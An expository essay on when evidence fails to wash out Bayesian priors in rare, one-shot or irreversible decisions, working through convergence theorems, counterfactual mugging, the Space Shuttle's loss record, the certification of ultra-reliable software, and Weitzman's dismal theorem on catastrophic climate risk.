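# Rare, one-shot and irreversible decisions where evidence cannot correct the prior

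## When does evidence make the starting prior stop mattering?

A Bayesian agent is a person, institution or machine that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hypotheses before seeing a given body of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Two agents can have different priors without either breaking a rule of probability. Critics of the Bayesian approach have long objected that if the prior is a matter of opinion, the conclusion seems to be one too.

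Washout is the process by which growing shared evidence brings agents with different priors to nearly the same posterior, so that their starting points no longer matter much. A casino or a car insurer can rely on washout with some confidence. There is much less reason to rely on it when deciding how high to build a sea wall against a flood that nobody has seen, or whether to release an organism that nobody could recall. The event may be too rare to leave a record, the choice may come only once, the disaster may remove the people who would have learned from it, a mistake may be irreversible, or the world may change faster than anyone can study it.

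### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take two rival hypotheses about a coin: it is fair, or it lands heads two times in three. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A head has probability 2/3 if the coin is biased and 1/2 if it is fair, so each head carries a likelihood ratio of 4/3 in favour of bias. Each tail carries a ratio of 2/3, which counts against it. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

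posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a run of observations the ratios multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

In the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, the prior is a constant added once, while each new observation adds another term, the log of its likelihood ratio. Each ratio must be calculated given the earlier observations, which makes no difference if the tosses are independent.

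Suppose a sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 that the coin is biased and a believer starts at 1,000 to 1. After 30 tosses with 20 heads, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 5.5, so the sceptic is at roughly 1 to 180 and still confident that the coin is fair. After 300 tosses with 200 heads, they multiply to about 24 million, which puts the sceptic at 24,000 to 1 in favour of bias. Both agents then give the biased coin a probability of more than 99.99%.

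The two are still as far apart in log odds as they were at the start, with odds that differ by a factor of a million. The evidence has moved both so far in one direction that the difference no longer shows in their probabilities. If the evidence runs out early, their probabilities can still be far apart.

### An ordinary case of washout

A coin's chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, so a fuller prior spreads probability over that whole range. The Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), is a convenient choice. Its density at a chance p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). After h heads and t tails, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α+h, β+t), so the prior acts like α+β earlier tosses, α of them heads.

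Two agents are estimating the probability that a coin lands heads. One starts with the prior Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%, and the other with Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 90%. After both see 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the first agent's mean is 501/1,010, or 49.6%, and the second's is 509/1,010, or 50.4%. The priors now matter little because each has the weight of only ten tosses, compared with the 1,000 observed.

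The means come together quickly, with a gap of 8/(n+10) after n tosses, but the posteriors as a whole take longer to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, follows almost the same pair of agents, with priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1). It measures their disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, where 0 is full agreement and 1 is complete disagreement. On a simulated coin with a 65% chance of heads, the distance was still 0.23 after 600 tosses, when the two means were only about one percentage point apart. The distance falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

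A second simulation in the same lecture is more relevant to rare events. It draws many different coins from the sceptical prior and follows each for 2,000 tosses. The average distance at the end is 0.30, and the five slowest coins all had a chance of heads below 0.4%. The optimist's prior puts almost no probability on chances that low, so the optimist needs a very long run of tails to accept them. Even when trials are easy to repeat, then, the prior's influence lasts longest when the event is rare.

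### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The general confidence that evidence will wash out the prior rests on two theorems. Joseph Doob's, from 1953, concerns a single agent. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version that covers any hypothesis an endless sequence of observations would settle. The agent assigns probability 1 to its posterior converging to certainty in the hypothesis if it is true, and to certainty against it if it is false.

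The agent fails to converge only on a set of sequences with probability zero, but that probability comes from the agent's own prior. Gong and colleagues describe cases in which the agent's posterior on such a sequence converges to certainty in a falsehood, and the agent cannot tell this from success. For example, many standard priors for coin tossing give probability 1 to the hypothesis that the frequency of heads converges to a limit. An agent with such a prior would remain certain of this after every toss, even if the frequency never settled.

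Whether evidence corrects the starting prior depends partly on how many outcomes are possible. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) reports older results by the statistician David Freedman on processes with stable chances. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a coin or a die, a prior that puts some probability near every possible set of chances is practically sure to lead to the right one. With infinitely many possible outcomes, typical agents fail to converge on the truth for typical hypotheses ("typical" in a technical, topological sense). Belot objects that agents are just as sure of success in the infinite case as in the finite one.

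David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem gives a condition under which two agents who update on the same stream of observations will come to agree. If the second agent gives positive probability to every event that the first considers possible, the first is certain that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future will converge to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both are certain of this. The condition is called absolute continuity, and Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe it as agreement on which events are possible.

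When absolute continuity fails, no amount of data is guaranteed to bring two agents into agreement. If one is certain that a coin has a 30% chance of heads and the other is certain of 75%, neither will ever change their estimate. In a milder case, one agent spreads probability evenly over chances of heads below one half, and the other spreads it evenly from 0 to 1. If the coin favours heads, the distance between their probability distributions grows towards its maximum, because the first agent ruled out the true chance from the start. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity and that the condition already assumes a great deal of agreement.

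The evidence also has to be shared, and the agents have to trust it. A comment under *Understanding the merging of opinions*, an online explainer, gives a counterexample in which someone reports a long run of heads to Alice and Bob. Alice gives 40% to the coin always landing heads, 20% to a fair coin whose reporter passes on only the heads, and 40% to a fair coin with honest reports. Bob swaps the first two figures. The run of heads soon all but rules out the third explanation. Each report is equally likely under the other two, so Alice's odds between them stay at two to one and Bob's at one to two, however long the reports continue.

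Finally, both results hold only in the limit of an endless stream of evidence, so a finite amount of shared evidence can still drive two agents further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts follow an election with four candidates, two from each party. After learning who won the primaries, one expert lowers their estimate of the first party's chance of winning from 5/12 to 1/3, and the other raises theirs from 7/12 to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. The first thinks the party nominated its weaker candidate and the second thinks it nominated its stronger one, so the same news has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the first expert and above 1 for the second.

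### How much evidence, and by when

Neither theorem gives a time by which agreement must occur, but the odds form of Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how many observations are needed to reach even odds. The estimate is the log of the odds to overcome divided by the average log likelihood ratio of one observation. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 60% chance of heads, and an agent starts at a million to one against the 60% coin. If the coin is in fact biased, the agent needs about 690 tosses to reach even odds. If the bias is only 51%, the agent needs about 69,000. In both cases, an agent who must choose after 500 tosses will usually make the choice the prior favored.

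The count of observations can also mislead. Effective sample size is the amount of evidence that bears on the question at hand, as opposed to the number of observations made. One of Belot's examples has a coin that might be a nickel, a dime or a quarter, with a bias towards heads or towards tails. An infinite run of tosses reveals the bias and leaves the denomination exactly as uncertain as before, so for that second question the effective sample size is zero. More often it is small because the observations repeat one another. If every pair among n observations has the same correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

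n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand observations are worth about ten, and a million would still be worth about ten. Return to the agents with means of 10% and 90%: if their thousand tosses are worth only ten, half of them heads, they end up at 30% and 70%.

Whether a remaining disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000 if a hazard is real. It is worth taking when the probability of the hazard exceeds one in a thousand. An agent whose prior is one in a hundred should take the precaution, and one whose prior is one in a hundred thousand should not. The evidence would need a total likelihood ratio of about ten against the hazard to change the first agent's choice, and about a hundred in favour of the hazard to change the second's. If the best obtainable evidence has a ratio of three either way,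 neither agent's choice will change, however carefully they study it. Such a decision is prior-bound, meaning that the prior determines the best option because the available evidence is too weak to change it.

Writers on these problems often call the world "non-ergodic", a word with three meanings. It can mean that an agent can leave some states and never return to them. It can also mean that the average over time for one agent differs from the average over many parallel cases. For example, a gambler who stakes everything on each of a long series of favourable bets goes broke, even though the mean wealth across all such gamblers rises. The third meaning is that past frequencies do not predict future ones.

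### Updating agents and committed agents

The agents so far have been updating agents, which revise their probabilities on what they observe and then pick the act that is best by the posterior. Decision theorists contrast them with committed, or updateless, agents. A committed agent begins by comparing policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best from its prior and follows it whatever it sees.

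In ordinary cases, a committed agent, which chooses a policy using its prior and never updates, behaves the same as an agent that updates on evidence. Suppose a coin has either a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, with equal prior probability, and an agent sees one toss before betting on the next at even money. The committed agent compares four policies: always bet heads, always bet tails, copy the first toss, or bet against it. The first two win half the time. Copying wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and betting against the first toss wins 18% of the time. So the committed agent chooses to copy, and when the first toss lands tails it bets on tails. After the same toss, the updating agent raises its probability for the tails-heavy coin to 90%, calculates an 82% chance of another tail, and makes the same bet.

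The reason is general. Seen from the prior, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(o) × u(o, π(o))

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, P(o) is the prior probability of seeing o, and u(o, a) is the expected payoff of act a by the posterior after o. Each term contains only what the policy does after that one observation. The best policy therefore takes each observation separately and picks the act with the highest posterior payoff, which is exactly the updating agent's procedure. The committed agent learns from observations, in everything it does, whenever what it does after one observation cannot affect its payoff after another.

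That condition explains why two online comments seem to disagree. A comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a committed agent's learning as reacting to news the way its past self would want. Another, under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), holds that no agent can both be perfectly faithful to its prior and learn, because learning eventually means letting go of the worlds that turned out not to be actual. The first comment is right wherever the terms of the sum are separate, but the second has force where they are entangled.

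The standard case of entanglement is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. An updating agent that has seen tails keeps its money, since paying now brings it nothing. A committed agent compares the policies by their expected value before the toss. Paying on tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. The expected value can no longer be split into separate sums for heads and tails, because the payoff after heads depends on what the policy does after tails. Nesov stipulates that the offer will never come again, which strengthens the intuition against paying. According to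 LessWrong, the forum where the puzzle circulated, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly.

One defence of updating assumes that evidence will arrive to correct the prior. It holds that an agent which pays Omega ignores what it knows for the sake of a prior, while an updating agent lets the facts correct it. The claim to test is that in rare, one-shot and irreversible decisions those facts do not arrive in time, which would leave an updating agent as bound to its prior as one that committed to a policy in advance. How much the two agents differ in practice and what happens when a wrong act ends learning altogether are separate questions.

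## How much does a record without disasters show?

If an event is unlikely on each trial, the record will usually contain no occurrences, and many different probabilities could have produced the same record. Rarity is therefore the simplest reason for evidence to fall short. This section deals only with how often to expect the event, since its severity is a separate uncertainty.

### The likelihood of an empty record

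Suppose an event has the same probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation works for small p because the logarithm of 1 − p is then very close to −p. The product np is the expected number of events in n trials. If np is 0.01, the chance of a record with no events is 99%. That chance falls to 90% when np is 0.1, 37% when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3.

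If a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected number in a thousand years is 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance of seeing none. A thousand years without a disaster therefore favors the hypothesis that it is impossible by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. An agent who began at even odds between the two hypotheses would still assign a probability of 47.5% to the one-in-10,000 hypothesis.

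The same holds for any two chances well below 1/n. A record without disasters is nearly certain under either one, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and the posterior has almost the same shape as the prior over that whole range.

Statisticians often summarise a record of n trials without a disaster by the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p, the chance of disaster per trial. The bound is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is 12.5% after 24 clean trials (11.7% without the approximation) and 1% after 300.

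The 95% means that a clean record would turn up only about 5% of the time if p were at the bound. To get a probability for p itself, we need a prior. With a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n+1), so the bound is again roughly 3/n. Other priors can give quite different results. An agent who thinks p must be either one in ten or zero, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of one in ten, still has odds of about 42 to 1 after 30 clean trials, although the rule of three puts the upper bound at one in ten.

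A clean record can still be useful. If a risk of 1 in 100 per trial is tolerable, 300 clean trials will convince most people that the risk is low enough, unless they started with extreme odds. If the tolerable risk is 1 in a million, the same assurance takes three million clean, independent trials of the same thing.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of failure from within the programme. Working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and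 expect to lose only one.

The 24 flights could do little to settle the disagreement. A run of 24 successes has a probability of 99.98% at the managers' figure and 78.6% at the engineers' figure. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of about 1.27, enough to raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 56%. Feynman compared this use of past success to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Surviving one pull of the trigger is similarly weak evidence, favouring an empty six-shooter over one with a single bullet by a factor of 1.2.

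It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to favour the managers' estimate by a factor of 20, since each success favours it by a factor of only about 1.01. The Shuttle flew fewer than half that many times in total. But a loss is a thousand times as probable if the risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000. Someone who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the managers' estimate before the first launch would have been at about 1.27 to 1 after Challenger.

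That calculation assumes that the believer gave some probability, however small, to the engineers' figure. A manager could instead have held a prior such as Beta(1, 99,999), which also has a mean of 1 in 100,000. It has the weight of 100,000 imaginary flights and puts practically no probability on a risk as high as 1%. One loss in 25 flights moves its mean to about 1 in 50,000. This manager would still think the Shuttle extremely safe after the accident that brought the believer, who started with much the same estimate, almost to even odds on the engineers' figure.

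The Shuttle retired after 135 flights and two losses, the second being Columbia in 2003, a loss rate of 1.5%. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights would be 24%. If it were the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the probability of two or more would be about one in a million. NASA changed the vehicle after the accidents, so the risk was not the same on every flight, but the gap between the record and the managers' figure is far too wide for those changes to explain.

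The engineers did not get their better estimate from the Shuttle's clean record. A much longer record was available: NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 fairer for mature rockets and believed that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle also carried two solid rockets, which doubled the risk from that source. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. (The Shuttle's own seals had also eroded on earlier flights, a kind of evidence that a bare count of losses leaves out.)

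### Estimating a probability from zero failures

An analyst with no data on other rockets might choose a prior meant to express ignorance. Two textbook options are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). The Jeffreys prior is attractive because it gives the same answer when the problem is restated on another scale, such as odds. With a Beta(α, β) prior, the mean failure probability after n flights without a failure is α/(n + α + β). After 24 such flights, the mean is 1/26 for the uniform prior and 0.5/25 for the Jeffreys prior.

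| Shuttle record | Observed rate | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flights, no loss | 0% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 25 flights, one loss | 4.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 135 flights, two losses | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

Before Challenger, two priors that both supposedly represent ignorance gave estimates of the loss rate that differed by a factor of almost two. More flights without a loss would not have reduced that ratio. After 10,000 of them, the estimates would be 1 in 10,002 and 1 in 20,002. The first would still be about twice the second, because with no losses the numerator of each estimate is just the prior's α. Each loss adds 1 to both numerators, so one loss brings the ratio down to about 1.3, and ten in a long record would bring it down to about 1.05.

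Although the difference between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000 is negligible for a coin, it doubles the expected loss from a catastrophe, and so doubles the value of a precaution against it.

### How many events it takes

The Shuttle table suggests that the prior loses influence as events accumulate, and that trials matter only because they produce events. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017) proved a general version of this in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*. Their theorem covers priors whose density is positive and continuous between 0 and 1 and behaves like a power function near each end. Near 0, this means that the density divided by p^(α−1), for some positive α, approaches a positive limit as p shrinks. Every Beta prior meets these conditions.

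For such a prior and any tolerance ε, there is a number N such that whenever the expected number of events, np, is at least N, the posterior mean falls within a fraction ε of the true p with probability at least 1 − ε. N depends on the prior and on ε but not on p. The best earlier result, which Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1990, required np to exceed a threshold proportional to 1/p. That threshold is a million times higher for an event with a one-in-a-million chance than for one that is nearly certain.

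With a uniform prior, N = 2/ε³ expected events are enough for an agent's estimate to be within a fraction ε of the true chance with probability at least 1 − ε. To be within 50% of the truth at least half the time, an agent needs at most 16 expected events, which means 1,600 trials if the chance is 1 in 100 and 1.6 million if it is 1 in 100,000. To be within 10% at least nine times in ten, it needs at most 2,000 expected events. The bound is crude and fewer would do, but no refinement would make a record with no events sufficient.

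Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that no rule that lets n grow more slowly than 1/p will work. With a uniform prior, for example, the posterior mean after n trials is at least 1/(n + 2), whatever happens in those trials. If the true p is less than half of that, the estimate is certain to be more than twice the true value. If the Shuttle's true failure rate had been 1 in 100,000, the estimate after 24 flights would still have been at least 3.8%, nearly 4,000 times too high.

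Comparisons between risks have the same difficulty. Fudenberg and colleagues begin with a physician choosing between a routine operation and a newly approved drug, either of which can, in rare cases, cause a life-threatening complication. Suppose the operation has caused one complication in 10,000 patients and the drug none in 100. With uniform priors, the posterior means are 2/10,002 and 1/102, so the physician rates the drug as about 49 times as dangerous as the operation. Nearly all of that ratio comes from the small size of the drug's trial. The theorem's version for comparisons guarantees a low probability of a badly wrong ranking only if enough complications are expected from the more dangerous treatment and enough patients have received the other one.

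If the prior is not well-behaved, np may be the wrong quantity to count. For example, a prior density proportional to e^(−1/p) falls towards zero extremely fast as p shrinks, so it represents an agent who is almost sure that the risk is not tiny. After n clean trials the posterior density is proportional to e^(−1/p − np), which peaks at p = 1/√n. After ten thousand clean trials, this agent's best guess is still about 1%, compared with about 0.01% under a uniform prior. The number of trials needed to bring the estimate close to a true chance p grows with the square of 1/p. For a chance of 1 in 100,000, it is on the order of ten billion.

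Even within the well-behaved class, no single N works for every agent. An agent with the prior Beta(j, 1), equivalent to remembering j events, needs an N greater than j/3, so a strong enough prior can require arbitrarily many events. An agent also cannot check whether the condition holds, because np depends on p, which is unknown. An empty record is a sign that the condition does not hold, since records are rarely empty when np is above 3.

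### Software that must run a billion hours

Aviation authorities set a safety target far stricter than any feasible record could confirm. The most quoted figure for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that it leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

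By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years if one copy is tested. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on one 10-hour mission in a billion. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they remark that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

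Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet a billion-to-one target once 23 bugs were removed. But the remaining bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

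The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. The gain depends on independence, and testing for independence means waiting for joint failures, which are extremely rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might assume independence and conclude that the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it really was. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

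Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by Bayesian reasoning. They took the failure rate as unknown and constant, gave it a flat prior, and supposed that the program had run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another thousand, so an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Feynman had judged the Shuttle's main engines similarly. They had run for 250,000 seconds, or about 500 missions' worth. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

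An assessor with a stronger prior can claim more, but the extra confidence comes from the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a thousand-hour test without failing. They worked out which priors would let the assessor conclude that the program meets the requirement. One such prior already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test raised to 50%, and another started at 49.9%.

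The same arithmetic applies to experience with a development method. If a method has produced an adequate program in all n attempts, a uniform prior on its success rate gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next program will also be adequate. After ten successes in ten attempts, the next program still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors because the available methods of estimating them were not considered reliable enough. They prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the guidelines still required a very low failure probability but accepted insufficient evidence for it. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message was still valid. Cheaper computing had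 made very long simulated tests possible, but assessors then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the results. The requirement for the protection system of one proposed British reactor had reached one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than for a reactor twenty years earlier. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

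### The worst prior that fits the evidence

When a conclusion depends mostly on the prior, an assessor can at least avoid building beliefs into it that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed, requires only a few probabilities from the assessor, such as the probability that the chance of failure on each use is below one in a million, or between one in a million and one in ten thousand. Many priors are consistent with these probabilities. The method updates all of them on the test record and gives the least favourable result.

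After a clean record, the worst prior puts its weight on a failure rate high enough to matter later but low enough to have escaped detection so far. Tests would have exposed software with a much higher failure rate.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much this caution increases the number of failure-free uses required. With a uniform prior, 4,602 uses without failure are enough to reach a 99% probability that the next 46 uses all succeed. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges are cut. Two longer-range targets also require 4,602 uses under the uniform prior, but up to 52,000 under the conservative method. The observations and the stated beliefs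 agree with the uniform prior throughout, so the roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the prior that the assessor did not specify.

Even after nine failures, the conservative method requires more than five times as many uses as the uniform prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports a similar gap for self-driving cars. In a case with 43 recorded deaths, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as a classical test or the textbook priors. These results are consistent with the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues, which gives a threshold for each well-behaved prior separately. The conservative method instead uses the worst prior in a whole set, which puts all its probability on a few isolated values.

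If an assessor can justify a positive prior probability that the software has no faults, even the worst-case probability of surviving a fixed number of future uses approaches 1 as failure-free uses accumulate. But if the assessor assumes nothing else, the worst-case probability of surviving forever stays at that prior probability, however long the clean record, because a fault that causes failures rarely enough would have left the same record. A single failure then removes all assurance about future uses, and no later run of successes restores it.

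Salako and Muhammad accept that for ultra-high targets the partial beliefs will "strongly influence the inference". In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had suggested avoiding this problem by designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure.

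## Can experience settle how bad the worst case could be?

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about how often they would lose a Shuttle, but not about how bad a loss would be. Many other hazards have no fixed size. The next epidemic or the next century of warming could be a little worse than anything on record or a hundred times worse. The case for a precaution against such hazards may depend on the tail, the part of the probability distribution that covers extreme, improbable outcomes. Most observations fall near the middle of the distribution, so they carry little information about its tail.

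In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. If a catastrophe has no upper limit on its size, and people have to estimate from a finite record how widely outcomes vary, then the expected loss is infinite under the utility function economists normally use, however long the record. Weitzman applied the theorem to climate change, but the proof isn't specific to climate.

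### From an unknown spread to an infinite loss

Let C be future consumption, after any damage, as a multiple of today's. Weitzman worked with its logarithm, Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means no change and Y = −2.3 means a fall of 90%. Suppose Y is normally distributed with a known mean μ and a standard deviation s.

An extra unit of consumption matters more to poorer people. The usual utility function sets its value at C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption. If s is known, the expected value of an extra unit is

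e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite, because the normal distribution's probabilities fall faster than the value of consumption rises.

In practice an agent has to estimate s from n past observations of Y. Weitzman used a family of priors that includes the standard one, proportional to 1/s, which gives the same answer whatever the unit of measurement. The data nearly rule out values of s much smaller than the observed spread, but they only make much larger values improbable. The agent's forecast is an average of normal distributions, one for each possible s, weighted by the posterior probability of that s. Despite their small weights, the very wide distributions supply nearly all the probability far from the mean.

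With the standard prior, that average is a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. It resembles a normal distribution in the middle, but far out its density falls only as 1/|Y|^(n+1). The table compares the chances of an outcome far below the mean, with distance measured in units of the observed spread.

| Forecast | More than 5 units below | More than 10 units below |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 10 observations | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1.3 million |
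| Student-t, 100 observations | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 2 × 10^16 |
| Normal, spread known | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 |

After a hundred observations, the chance at five units is within a factor of about four of the normal figure, but at ten units it is still more than six million times the normal figure.

The last step multiplies each outcome's probability by the value of an extra unit of consumption there. Take η = 2 and ten observations with a spread of 0.1, or about 10% of consumption. As outcomes get worse, the product at first shrinks. Once consumption falls to about 0.4% of today's level, the product starts to grow without limit, because the value of an extra unit rises exponentially with the drop in log consumption, while the probability falls only as a power of that drop. With 100 observations, this turning point is at about 10^−22 of today's level. More data move it further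 out but never remove it, so the sum over all outcomes is infinite for any finite number of observations.

Weitzman proved the result for a wide class of distributions. It holds even for a distribution with a bounded range, such as the uniform, if the width of that range is unknown.

### A cap makes the answer finite

One way to remove the infinity is to rule out spreads above some limit. In the example with ten observations, assuming zero mean change and no discounting, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is 1.03 times its value today if the spread cannot exceed 3. With a limit of 4 it is 1.06 times, and with a limit of 5 it is about 160,000 times. The posterior probability that the spread exceeds 4 is between two and three in a quadrillion. Ten observations that cluster within about 10% of each other cannot help choose between a limit of 4 and a limit of 5, so the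 choice has to come from the prior.

Weitzman preferred to cap the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society in effect dies. He derived this minimum from λ, the rate at which society would give up consumption to lower the probability of its own end. Economists put a similar rate for individuals at roughly 100 times annual consumption, based on what people pay to reduce small risks of death. λ is presumably much larger for a civilisation, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

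With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. If a life-ending catastrophe has probability q, the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is

qλ / (1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's example, the probability of catastrophe is q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, which makes it worth giving up 83% of consumption. With λ = 100 the share is 33%, and with λ = 10,000 it is 98%. A tenfold disagreement about λ has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement about q, and no climate record provides evidence about λ.

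The theorem concerns a fixed number of observations, for which a low enough floor will make the expected value arbitrarily large. If the floor is fixed instead, enough observations will bring the expected value arbitrarily close to the correct one.

### What the critics established

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose model Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and extended his case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected that the usual utility function implies absurd choices when consumption is near zero. A society with that function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, agreed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility is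 bounded, the expected loss is finite even when the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify a larger sacrifice than a fat-tailed one.

Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the objections by their target and judged only the one about utility to be robust. He replaced the usual function with one in which the value of an extra unit of consumption levels off as consumption approaches zero, with a parameter, ν, controlling how soon. Under a very fat-tailed distribution of outcomes, the expected value of an extra unit was finite for every positive ν. It changed by a factor of about 10^8 between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, but hardly at all above 1. The answer is therefore stable if an analyst can defend a value of ν above 1. Otherwise, the difficulty of choosing λ is replaced by the difficulty of choosing ν.

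Millner also cited a theorem showing that, with bounded utility, sufficiently improbable events never change which policy ranks higher, and he concluded that this solves the problem for policy choice. But the larger the worst loss the bound allows, the more improbable an event must be before it stops affecting the decision.

Other objections concern the tail itself. Nordhaus thought it odd to model climate knowledge as a sample of observations plus an uninformative prior, since most of that knowledge comes from physics. Millner pointed out that another respected method for choosing an uninformative prior gives an exponential distribution for the spread s, which makes the forecast's tail fall faster than any power. That alone does not make the expected loss finite. If outcomes are normal given s, the tail falls roughly as e^(−c|Y|^(2/3)), for some constant c, and the value of consumption still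 rises faster than that. A finite answer needs a prior on s that falls about as fast as a normal distribution does, which is a strong assumption about spreads that nobody has observed.

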